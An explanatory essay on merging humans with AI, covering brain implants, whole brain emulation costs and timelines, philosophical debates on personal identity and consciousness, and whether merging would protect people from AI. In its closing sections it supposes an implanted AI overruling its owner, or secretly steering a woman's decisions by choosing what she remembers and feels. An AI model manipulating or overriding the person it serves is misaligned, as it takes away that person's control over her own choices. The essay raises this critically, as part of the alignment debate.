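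Even a perfect connection would need a code that the brain and the machine shared. People use language as their shared code. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a word as an index into a common codebook, and the concept it points to as private. These concepts vary more than people realise. The paper cites research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. A machine that bypassed words would have to learn what each user's brain activity meant.

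Tang and colleagues (2023) scanned people's brains while they listened to stories. A decoder trained on 16 hours of recordings from one person could recover the gist of a new story that person heard, but a decoder trained on someone else's brain did badly. Tang and Huth later reduced the training to about an hour by matching a new person's responses to those of people they had already studied. This suggests that different people's neural codes have a good deal in common. The brain could also do some of the learning, as it does when someone with a cochlear implant gradually learns to understand speech. Bostrom mentions this possibility but doubts that the benefits to healthy people would justify surgery.

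Brain implants would have to be much safer to justify surgery on healthy people than on patients. A 2023 review of BrainGate, a series of American trials, found six serious device-related complications among 14 people over 17 years, though none led to death, permanent disability or a brain infection. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept such risks, but someone who wants quicker answers from ChatGPT probably would not, since a phone gives them the same answers without an operation.

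Making implants safer tends to make the connection coarser. NEO's electrodes stay outside the brain's tissue, but there are only eight, and they detect the combined activity of very large groups of neurons. Ultrasound could remove the need for electrodes, but today it measures blood flow instead of neural spikes. Merge Labs is relying on its molecules to overcome this trade-off. Healthy people probably won't volunteer for a merger unless someone does overcome it.

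## Could a human mind be moved into a computer?

Uploading would avoid the trade-off between safe implants and detailed ones, because it would not require keeping living tissue connected to a machine. Technicians would preserve a brain, scan it, and run a model of it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for this in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after an Oxford workshop with experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. They left philosophers to decide whether an emulation would be the same person as the original.

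An emulation has to do more than imitate someone. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing, because it would reproduce the brain processes that produced the diary.

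### Scan, reconstruct, run

To scan a brain, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain and records no electrical activity, so the scan can preserve a person's memories only if they are stored in the brain's structure. There is good evidence that they are. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients wake up with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact.

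It is less clear which structures hold the memories. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), cold makes some of the tiny spines on neurons disappear, and they grow back in the same places when the tissue warms up. Something other than the spines must therefore record where they belong.

Reconstruction turns the images into a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Engineers then have to work out how each cell behaves. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Electron microscopes also reveal little about a cell's chemistry. A newer method swells the tissue until light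 microscopes can resolve its synapses, the junctions between neurons. It also lets researchers label particular proteins.

To run the model, a computer has to update every neuron many times a second. Most fly models use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge, and fire when their charge reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron loses 10% of its charge every millisecond and fires at 15 units. If it receives 2 units per millisecond, it fires after 14 milliseconds, but if it receives 1, its charge levels off at 10 and it never fires. The model also needs a virtual or robotic body, since people deprived of sensation or movement start to think less clearly within days.

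### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain. These are the most important for their argument:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in classic AI, with no neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons, when they fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels of each cell |
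| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 8–9 | Also how proteins combine and where they are in the cell |
| 11 | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that some elements of level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the required level a central and unresolved question.

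The choice of level is a trade-off between how much of the brain must be measured and how much must be understood. An engineer who wants to run an old console's games on a modern computer could measure every transistor and simulate the whole circuit without knowing what any part was for. If she understood the processor's instructions, she could reproduce those instead, with far less measurement and computing power. A level 10 model of a brain would need little theory but an impossibly detailed scan, while a level 1 model would need almost no scanning but a complete theory of how people think. Anyone who had that theory could probably build an AI without copying a brain.

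Simulating a brain at any level above the lowest works only if the details below that level average out. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows without following each atom, but they cannot predict turbulence from large-scale measurements alone. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain is more like turbulence, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

### Flies, worms and a speck of mouse

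A fruit fly is the most complex adult animal with a complete connectome. The FlyWire map, published in 2024, covers the 139,255 neurons of a female fly's brain. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, for a total of 166,691 neurons. Imaging took seven microscopes 13 months, and correcting the reconstruction took about 44 person-years. The researchers think they found essentially every traceable neuron, but only 40% of the connections they detected run between two neurons they had identified and checked.

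Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they stimulated the neurons that detect sugar, the model partly reproduced the fly's feeding response. The result is impressive for such a crude model and suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal of behaviour.

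The fly result is weaker evidence about people. Mineault points out that one fly's brain is wired much like another's and that this wiring determines much of the fly's behavior, whereas the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. Feeding is an instinct that all healthy flies share. A model of a person would have to reproduce what that person had learned, and this is where people differ most from one another.

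In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a replica of the fly's brain to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form memories because its synapses never change. The replica has 139,255 neurons but no nerve cord. In a real fly, the nerve cord helps turn the brain's commands into leg movements, so other software had to do that job.

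In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented for Google a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. People then posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the code behind the demos and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song and barely used its vision. In other projects, programmers had added a flexible learning system or adjusted the connections until the fly could play, so the fly's own wiring contributed little.

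In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a better test, in which researchers train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers the training. Passing would show that the scan had captured something about that animal, not only about its species.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why a map of a brain's connections is not enough to simulate it. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Computer models now reproduce some of its basic behaviour, but Zanichelli and colleagues found none that included neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules, and none that could predict more than seconds ahead. Between 40 and 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between worms, and nobody knows how much those differences matter.

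The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or 0.2% of its brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses. A human sample of about the same size contains some 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked 104 of them.

| Model or map | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
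|---|---|---|
| Worm models | Some basic behaviour, for seconds | Neuropeptides, much of each cell's electrical behaviour |
| Fly brain model, 2024 | Parts of feeding and grooming circuits | Differences between cells' electrical properties, learning, a body |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | Walking, turning and grooming in a virtual body | The nerve cord, learning and memory |
| Mouse cubic millimetre | The structure of 0.2% of a brain | The other 99.8%, and checks on most neurons |
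| Human-scale simulations | Activity in a network approaching the size of a human brain | Any real person's wiring |

### From a fly to a person

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly 614,000 times as many as a fly's 140,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

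| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Uncompressed images | About 160 terabytes | About 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |

The mouse figure is close to a separate 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, which Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The Trust put the cost of a mouse connectome at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The imaging would take twenty microscopes about five years.

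Proofreading is the step that AI is most likely to make cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods reduce errors enough that proofreading need cost no more than imaging. That would cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain to perhaps half a billion dollars. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so mapping one would still cost more than a trillion dollars.

The cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years since 1986 and could keep falling. At that rate, it would drop from $100 to about 12 cents by the late 2070s, low enough to map a human brain for $10 billion. AI could bring that date forward by decades. But human neurons are much larger than those of a fish larva and have more connections, so each will cost more to trace.

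Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a model of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, roughly the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the leading AI chips of 2025. AI companies already own far more chips than that, but moving data between them fast enough would be difficult. A more detailed model would also need many more chips.

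The hardest problem is finding out how the cells behave. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. In mice, researchers have recorded a million neurons at once, which is only about 1% of the brain. Physical limits may prevent anyone from recording much more than 100 million at once. To emulate a person, researchers will therefore have to infer most of what each cell does from its shape and chemistry, which they don't yet know how to do even in a worm.

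Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning the rules in small animals, where scientists can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to larger ones. On their report's website, they say that faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The plan is sensible, but rules that work in a fly may not carry over to a human cortex.

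### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory or related brain imaging, and the rest had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey defined whole brain emulation as a digital brain whose "behavioral responses to inputs and outputs would be indistinguishable" from those of the original.

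Respondents considered a case where scientists had an animal's perfectly preserved brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. They estimated the chance that scientists could in theory use these to make an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median answer was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded the animal's own brain cells.

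They also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents disagreed a good deal around these medians. The median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. About one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved. Only about 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory specialists replied, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts are less likely to have been overrepresented.

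People who work on emulation are more hopeful. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute that employs one of Zanichelli's co-authors, says that a human brain will eventually be emulated, probably in a few decades. The worm is a reason to side with the more cautious view, because its wiring has been public for 40 years and the median respondent still expected an emulation to take another two decades.

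### Replacing one neuron at a time

Another engineering route is gradual replacement, in which tiny devices take over from neurons while the brain keeps working. Each device would have to detect everything that reaches the neuron it replaces, including chemical signals, and send the right signals on to thousands of others. It would also need power and must not crowd or overheat the surrounding tissue.

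The number of neurons is also daunting. Replacing the brain's 86 billion neurons at one per second would take more than 2,700 years. Finishing in ten years would mean replacing about 270 every second without pause, while the brain kept learning and changing.

This route has one advantage over scanning a preserved brain, which is that the devices would record each neuron at work, providing the data that raised the survey's median estimate from 40% to 62%. But even observing a whole living brain in that much detail may be impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss a proposal for a trillion microscopic probes connected by a network of fibres. The fibres alone would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the volume of blood in the brain, and might obstruct blood flow. Magnetic resonance imaging would be safer, but the movement of water molecules in living tissue limits its resolution to about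 8 micrometres, which is more than a thousand times too coarse.

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that gradual replacement of the brain is unlikely to come first, because anyone with the devices it requires could more easily use them to take apart and scan a preserved brain. That makes it the least promising form of uploading for someone hoping to merge before AI overtakes people. Sandberg and Bostrom think people might come to prefer gradual replacement later, since it could ease the fear of losing consciousness.

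### If AI comes first

Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI researchers better than any human will probably arrive in 2027. That is almost 50 years before the survey's date for a 10% chance of a human emulation and almost a century before its median date. Even if the AI forecast is several decades too early, these systems will probably arrive before a human emulation does.

Superhuman AI could make emulation possible sooner. AI already does most of the neuron tracing, and better systems might design microscopes, plan experiments and discover how a cell's structure determines its behaviour. The neuroscientists in the survey were not asked to assume such help, and those who expected it might have given much earlier dates. But AI could not speed up every step equally, because somebody would still have to build the microscopes and wait for animals to learn and behave.

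Progress might also be abrupt. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that if computing power were the last obstacle, society would see emulations of larger and larger animals and have time to prepare. If the last obstacle were working out how to interpret scans or model neurons, emulation might advance quickly from simple animals to humans once researchers solved it. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that data is now a bigger bottleneck than hardware, which makes abrupt progress more plausible.

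An upload that arrived after superhuman AI would have little to offer an employer or an army. It would start with the abilities of one human, while the AI would already outperform experts. Faster chips would speed up both. The upload's owner could try to redesign it to keep up, but the changes needed might leave little of the original person. Investors once had a reason to fund emulation because it could provide cheap copied workers, but they would lose that reason if AI could already do the work. People might still want uploads in order to live longer, which is a good reason to build them even if they could not compete with AI.

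Some people favour emulation because they hope it could produce machine minds with human values. Nobody has written down everything people care about in a form a computer can follow. A faithful emulation of a kind and honest person would not need such a list, because the scan would copy that person's values. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the weaker hope that AI with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align.

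But partial success could produce an AI that learns as well as a brain without having any person's memories, affections or conscience. Sandberg and Bostrom note that if researchers could efficiently simulate the small circuits of the cortex and their learning rules, AI developers could use them as a general learning system. They count this as a possible benefit of the research, but it is a danger for anyone who wants emulation because it would preserve human values. The learning rules would also be available before a complete emulation, which needs both the rules and a full scan. A company that had the rules would be unlikely to wait decades for the scan.

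Rapid AI progress makes this danger less important, because developers are approaching superhuman AI without copying the brain. It also removes most of the reason to take the risk, since emulations can be the first superhuman minds only if they arrive before superhuman AI. If emulation arrives at the survey's median date, that would require holding AI back for about a century.

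## Would the person survive a merger?

Suppose that by 2150 machinery has gradually replaced every neuron in every adult's head. The people who went through this still run governments, quarrel with their families and remember their schooldays. One historian might write that humanity merged with its machines, and another that humanity died out and left behind machines that resemble it. On Chalmers's list of possible futures, the first outcome is integration and the second is extinction. The historians could agree about every operation and everything anyone said or did, and still disagree about which outcome occurred, because they hold different theories of what a person is.

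The question of whether the person survives hardly arises for someone who keeps their whole brain and adds an implant. It becomes serious when machinery takes over the brain's work, as in gradual replacement or uploading. Chalmers calls it "literally a life-or-death question" for anyone considering an upload that destroys the brain.

### A patient called Dave

Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After 100 months he has no neurons left, but he tells the same jokes and remembers the same wedding. If the clinic then copies the finished system into a second body and switches it on, two systems will claim to be Dave, and both will remember the surgery.

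When philosophers ask whether Dave survives, they mean whether anyone afterwards is the very same person, which is different from being exactly like him. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike but are still two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Dave could likewise change a great deal and survive, while a perfect copy of him might be somebody else.

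On bodily theories, a person lasts as long as enough of their brain does, even if its atoms are replaced. Parfit points out that a wooden ship repaired in harbour for fifty years may contain none of its original timber and still be the same ship. By that reasoning, Dave would survive if his surgeons used new living cells. His survival is harder to accept if they used silicon. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a stricter theory in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. On this theory, people are essentially the material they are made of, so thought cannot transfer to a different material. Dave would die at some point in the 100 months, though nobody could say in which month, and the copy would never have been him.

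On psychological theories, Dave survives if someone later has his memories, intentions and character, and has them because Dave did. He passes this test every month. But his copy passes it too, and two different people cannot both be Dave. Some philosophers say that Dave is whichever candidate is most closely related to him, which is presumably the system in his own head. But on this view, if the clinic had destroyed that system before switching on the copy, the copy would have been Dave. It seems odd for someone's survival to depend on what happened to a different machine.

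A third theory holds that a person is a pattern, much like software. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. On this view, both systems are Dave.

Parfit's own view is that identity is not what matters. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* put it as a formula:

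personal identity = *R* + *U*

*R* is the psychological relation between a person now and a person later, and *U*, or uniqueness, means that only one later person has that relation. Copying Dave removes *U* but leaves *R* as it was. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, compares this to a community where every child is a twin and children without a sibling suffer. If triplets were born, their parents would be foolish to mourn that none of them had a twin, since each child would have two siblings who could do for them what a twin does.

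| Theory | After 100 months | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A person is a living brain | Dave has died | Two machines resemble him |
| Psychological continuity | Dave is alive | Dave is the closest match, or neither |
| A person is a pattern | Dave is alive | Dave exists twice |
| Identity is not what matters | Dave has what matters | He has it twice |

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological theory and 17% a biological one. Respondents also considered a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. 38% said the traveller would survive, and 31% said the traveller would die. The survey did not cover uploading, which probably would have had less support as a form of survival, since a duplicate made of flesh raises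 no doubts about silicon.

Parfit thinks much of this dispute is about words. If someone knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, they learn nothing more about the hill by hearing the trees called a "copse". Similarly, once people know exactly what the surgeons did and how the patient thinks and behaves, there may be no further fact about whether he is "really" Dave. The two historians would then be describing the same events in different words.

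But Parfit makes an exception for consciousness. An injured insect that wriggles may be in great pain or may feel nothing, and he finds it incredible that these could be two descriptions of the same state. So the historians might still have a real disagreement about whether anyone in 2150 feels anything.

### Would Dave still be conscious?

Chalmers thinks so. His best-known arguments are in Chalmers (1995), *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Applied to Dave, the fading qualia argument runs as follows:

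1. Suppose that silicon cannot support experience, even when it does exactly what neurons do. Dave then feels nothing after month 100.
2. Surgeons could get from the original Dave to the final one by replacing a single neuron at a time, and he would function in the same way throughout.
3. His experience must therefore stop suddenly at one of these steps or fade over many of them.
4. If it stopped suddenly, swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
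5. If it faded, then halfway through Dave might see a tepid pink while sincerely describing a bright red. He would be conscious, rational and wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
6. Both possibilities are very implausible, so silicon probably can support experience.

This leaves open whether the final Dave has the same experiences as before. The dancing qualia argument is meant to show that he does:

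1. Suppose that the final Dave sees blue where the original saw red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten stages. Ten changes too small to notice cannot turn red into blue, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference.
3. Surgeons install the silicon circuit from that stage next to the neurons it would replace, with a switch between them.
4. Each time someone flips the switch, the colour Dave experiences changes.
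5. Both circuits do the same job, so his thoughts and words are just what they would have been anyway. He can stare at an apple while its colour dances back and forth and notice nothing.
6. This is extremely hard to believe, so the silicon circuit probably produces the same experience as the neurons.

Chalmers presents both as arguments about what is plausible, not as proofs. The philosopher John Searle imagined a different result, in which the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that such a realisation would have to show up in the brain's activity, which by hypothesis is organised just as it was before. This is a good answer to Searle, but it also shows that asking Dave would tell us little about whether he was still conscious.

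Other critics doubt that a healthy person must notice such changes. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the signals reaching the front of the brain stayed exactly the same, introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience. Some blind people insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that, unlike Dave, these people have impaired reasoning. But Dave counts as unimpaired only because he functions normally, and the dispute is about whether normal function guarantees normal experience. Anyone who distrusts the final Dave's claim to be conscious has little reason to trust what he says at month 50.

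*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) offers a more ingenious reply, which accepts that conscious people usually know what they are experiencing. If someone replaced a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, there would at some point be no fact about whether it was still a bronze statue, but it would never become a faint statue or a statue of someone else. If experience is a pattern of brain activity, Dave's could end in the same way. It would become indeterminate whether he was having his original, vivid experience or none at all, without his reds ever turning pink. He would never be both definitely conscious and mistaken about what he felt.

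This reply works only if consciousness has borderline cases, which many philosophers deny, and if the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. If the second assumption were false, the surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first, leaving a man who could still hear the crowd at a basketball game but had not noticed that he was blind, and Chalmers's argument would work again. Mogensen considers both assumptions plausible but controversial, and notes that Chalmers accepts a version of the second.

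Mogensen's reply shows that someone can reasonably believe silicon minds would feel nothing without accepting the absurdities in Chalmers's argument, though it does not show that this belief is true. A patient would therefore be taking a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

Even if Chalmers is right, his arguments cover only replacements that preserve the brain's organisation. A merger meant to keep people competitive with AI would have to change that organisation, because an exact duplicate of a person's brain would be no more intelligent than the original. His arguments therefore offer some reassurance about moving to a more durable brain, but less about major enhancement.

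### Schneider's case that merging could be death

Schneider worries that if microchips cannot support consciousness, people who used them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for it would become what philosophers call zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. She told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that consciousness might then be a "design ceiling" on how far people could enhance their intelligence. She also worries that even if chips can support consciousness, a person who made enough changes might become someone else.

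She leaves the first danger open in the interview. She suspects that people will eventually be able to find out whether chips are suitable, and says her book proposes two tests. She is blunter about uploading in Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, which quotes her as saying, "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you." Her claim about consciousness there is more certain than her own argument justifies.

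Her argument for the second half is against the pattern view. She takes an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. The scan works, but Jake finds himself still lying in the scanner, as ill as before. The android has his pattern and believes it is Jake. If having the right pattern were enough to be Jake, there would be two of him, yet the man in the scanner is plainly not the android.

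Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the scanner does this, but the android does not. She concludes that this condition would rule out any kind of uploading as a way to survive.

That is too quick. Dave's silicon brain never leaves his skull, so his path is as continuous as anyone's, and the condition excludes his copy but not him. It is less clear whether it excludes him if the devices in his head gradually transfer their work to a distant computer by radio, one of the methods Chalmers describes. To show that Dave died when his brain became silicon, Schneider would have to rely on her doubts about silicon, since the surgery doesn't change his psychology.

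Defenders of the pattern view can also accept that there are two Jakes. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, the philosopher Mark Walker treats a person as a type that can have several instances, or tokens. A novel, for example, survives when someone burns one copy. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects like this, whereas the leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as one particular thing. The comparison with a novel is also awkward because a book cannot fear being burned, while the Jake in the scanner still expects to die of his tumour even though the android is healthy.

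Parfit takes this fear seriously. In one of his stories, a scanner on Earth copies him to Mars but damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live. He talks by video link to his Replica, who loves his wife, will help care for his children and can finish the book he is writing. This consoles him only "a little". Parfit nevertheless argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and that the fear comes from a false belief that there is some deeper fact about who will wake up. Few people lose that belief, and he admits that those who reject it in theory may still feel as if it were true.

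### Does going slowly help?

Chalmers is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind and reasonably confident that people would survive it. If Dave is the same person at the end of each month as at the start, he must be the same person after all 100. Anyone who disagrees has to say which month killed him. If the surgeons instead replaced one neuron at a time, the fatal step would be the loss of a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time. To the objection that Dave dies gradually, Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and asks why that does not gradually kill people too.

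No particular speed seems to make the procedure fatal. If Dave can survive it over eight years, he can presumably survive it over a few hours or a few seconds, and then it is hard to see why replacing everything at once should be different. Chalmers uses this to argue that a person might survive instant uploading. A pessimist can reverse the argument and say that if instant replacement kills Dave, perhaps gradual replacement also kills him, but more slowly.

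Parfit compares two operations that replace a person's brain with a replica made of living cells. In one, surgeons replace the brain a hundredth at a time, inserting a replica of each part before removing the next. In the other, they remove every part before inserting any of the replicas. Both patients end up with the same new cells in the same places. On the theory that a person survives only if their brain does, the first patient lives and the second dies, although only the order of the steps differs. Parfit cannot believe that this order matters so much. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects to this style of argument because a fact that looks trivial on its own may matter a great deal if it determines whether someone lives or dies.

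Going slowly has at least two advantages. Dave can stay awake throughout, so his stream of consciousness need never break, and Chalmers regards an unbroken stream as extremely strong evidence that a person continues. Surgeons can also catch bad engineering and stop if Dave starts to slur his words or forget his children's names. Moravec's button, which lets a patient switch between brain tissue and its simulation, would help with this.

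However, the button could not detect a loss of consciousness, because a perfect simulation would make the patient report that nothing had changed. Parfit makes a similar point about identity. If a volunteer had half his brain and body replaced and then told everyone whether he had survived, his report would not answer the question, since any replica would claim to be him.

Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, the idea that gradual replacement kills a person will seem "faintly ridiculous". He is probably right about what people will believe, but they would be just as convinced if their friends felt nothing. Gradual replacement would therefore make people more likely to accept a loss of consciousness that had no outward signs, even though it would help them notice faulty devices.

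Enhancement adds another way for a loss to go unnoticed. Suppose each monthly upgrade preserves 99% of what remains of someone's original memories, aims and character. After 100 upgrades, they would have about 37% of what they started with. If each upgrade preserved only 95%, they would have less than 1%. Chalmers thinks a person survives such changes as long as each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. Parfit thinks direct connections matter as well as this continuity, and the person at the end would have few direct connections to the person at the beginning.

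Ordinary life has a similar effect. A woman of 80 may share few memories or ambitions with the girl she was at eight, but people don't usually conclude that the girl died. She had seventy years to change, though, and changed mostly through her own actions and experiences. Someone whose personality changed as much through eight years of software updates would have more reason to ask who chose the changes.

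### Persons, consciousness and values

A merger could preserve some of what people care about and lose the rest. It therefore helps to consider separately whether the individual survives, whether conscious experience still exists, and whether human values still influence what happens.

| Outcome | The individual | Consciousness | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact silicon replacement, if silicon can feel | Survives on most psychological theories | Continues | Continue |
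| Exact silicon replacement, if silicon cannot feel | Arguably does not survive | Ends | Still guide behaviour |
| A living brain with an implant that reshapes its owner's desires | Probably survives | Continues | May be lost |
| Humans die out and leave conscious AI that shares their values | Does not survive | Continues | Continue |

Values can outlast the person who held them, as they do when Parfit's Replica finishes his book and looks after his family. A Dave who felt nothing could likewise keep the original Dave's promises, pay for his daughter's education and attend her wedding. But if the original Dave also valued enjoying the wedding, that enjoyment would be lost. Preserving human goals is worth less if nobody has the experiences those goals were for.

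A person can also survive the loss of their values. The woman in Zohny and Savulescu's example, whose partner stimulates her brain whenever she doubts the relationship, is still alive and conscious, and on most theories she is still the same person. If an AI company could adjust its customers' desires through an implant, millions of people might end up in a similar condition, where they would count as having survived the merger but might want whatever suited the company.

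People who want to merge therefore need to decide what they hope to save. The dispute over Dave matters a great deal to someone who wants to live for a thousand years, because that person needs the individual to survive. It matters less to someone who mainly wants the future to contain happy and kind beings. Schneider notes that even people who think the self is an illusion might want a "successor" with a higher form of consciousness. They could create such a being without giving up their own brains.

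## Would merging protect people from AI?

Many supporters of a merger want it mainly for protection. Altman argued in his 2017 essay that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He would prefer "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He guessed that if people don't work out how to merge, their only role will be to start up digital intelligence before they fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree. According to Truthdig, he told The New Yorker a year earlier that any future without a merge would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

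Musk worries that people could become irrelevant to AI, as well as come into conflict with it. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same could happen to people. Verdict reports that he said at a 2019 Neuralink event that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind", but that a high-bandwidth implant would let people "go along for the ride". Fortune (2024) reports that he predicted AI would get "bored" waiting for people to communicate without such an implant.

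Dean Ball gave a more cautious version in Hyperdimensional. He thinks people will probably need to augment their brains to keep up with the information, invention and complexity that AI produces. He admits nobody knows whether this would be enough, but he fears humans may lose their primacy if they don't try.

The protective argument can be written out as follows:

1. Machines will become far more capable than unaided people.
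2. If those machines stay separate from people, they will defeat them, rule them or leave them behind.
3. People can join with the machines in time.
4. When a person and a machine join, their goals join too.
5. Merged people will therefore be safe from AI and keep a say in the future.

The argument that merging would protect people from AI depends mostly on the claim that joining two systems also joins their goals. If that claim is false, a merger could give a hostile machine access to the brain of the person who wanted protection from it.

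### Does joining systems join their goals?

Musk's reason for thinking so is an analogy with the brain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, quotes him as saying that a tightly connected AI "wouldn't be 'other'". It would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, deeper structures involved in emotion and basic drives. The cortex is much better at planning, yet many of its plans serve hunger, fear and affection, so a clever layer can work for a simpler one.

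But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and both die if it dies. A company, by contrast, trains an AI, runs it for millions of customers, and can keep running it after any one of them dies. Even in the brain, the cortex often overrides the limbic system, as when people go on hunger strike, take vows of celibacy or run into burning buildings. An AI that treated its owner as the cortex treats the limbic system would sometimes overrule that owner for reasons the owner couldn't follow.

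Altman's picture of humans and AI as one team has a similar gap. He wants the members to care about one another, but an AI that cares about people is roughly what alignment researchers are trying to build. Connecting an AI to a brain would not make it care, just as humans still fight one another despite belonging to one species. If an AI did care about people, it could join the team without being connected to anyone's brain. Russell argues that ordinary teams of people and AI also fail if their members have conflicting objectives, so recommending teamwork draws attention to the alignment problem without solving it.

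If a person merges with a more capable AI, the AI may also end up controlling their joint decisions. Suppose a woman with a two-way implant is deciding whether to take a job in another city. The AI brings the relevant facts to mind, works out the consequences, and makes one option feel right. She believes the decision was hers, but the AI chose what she remembered and how she felt about it. If its goals differed from hers, it could get the outcome it wanted without overruling her.

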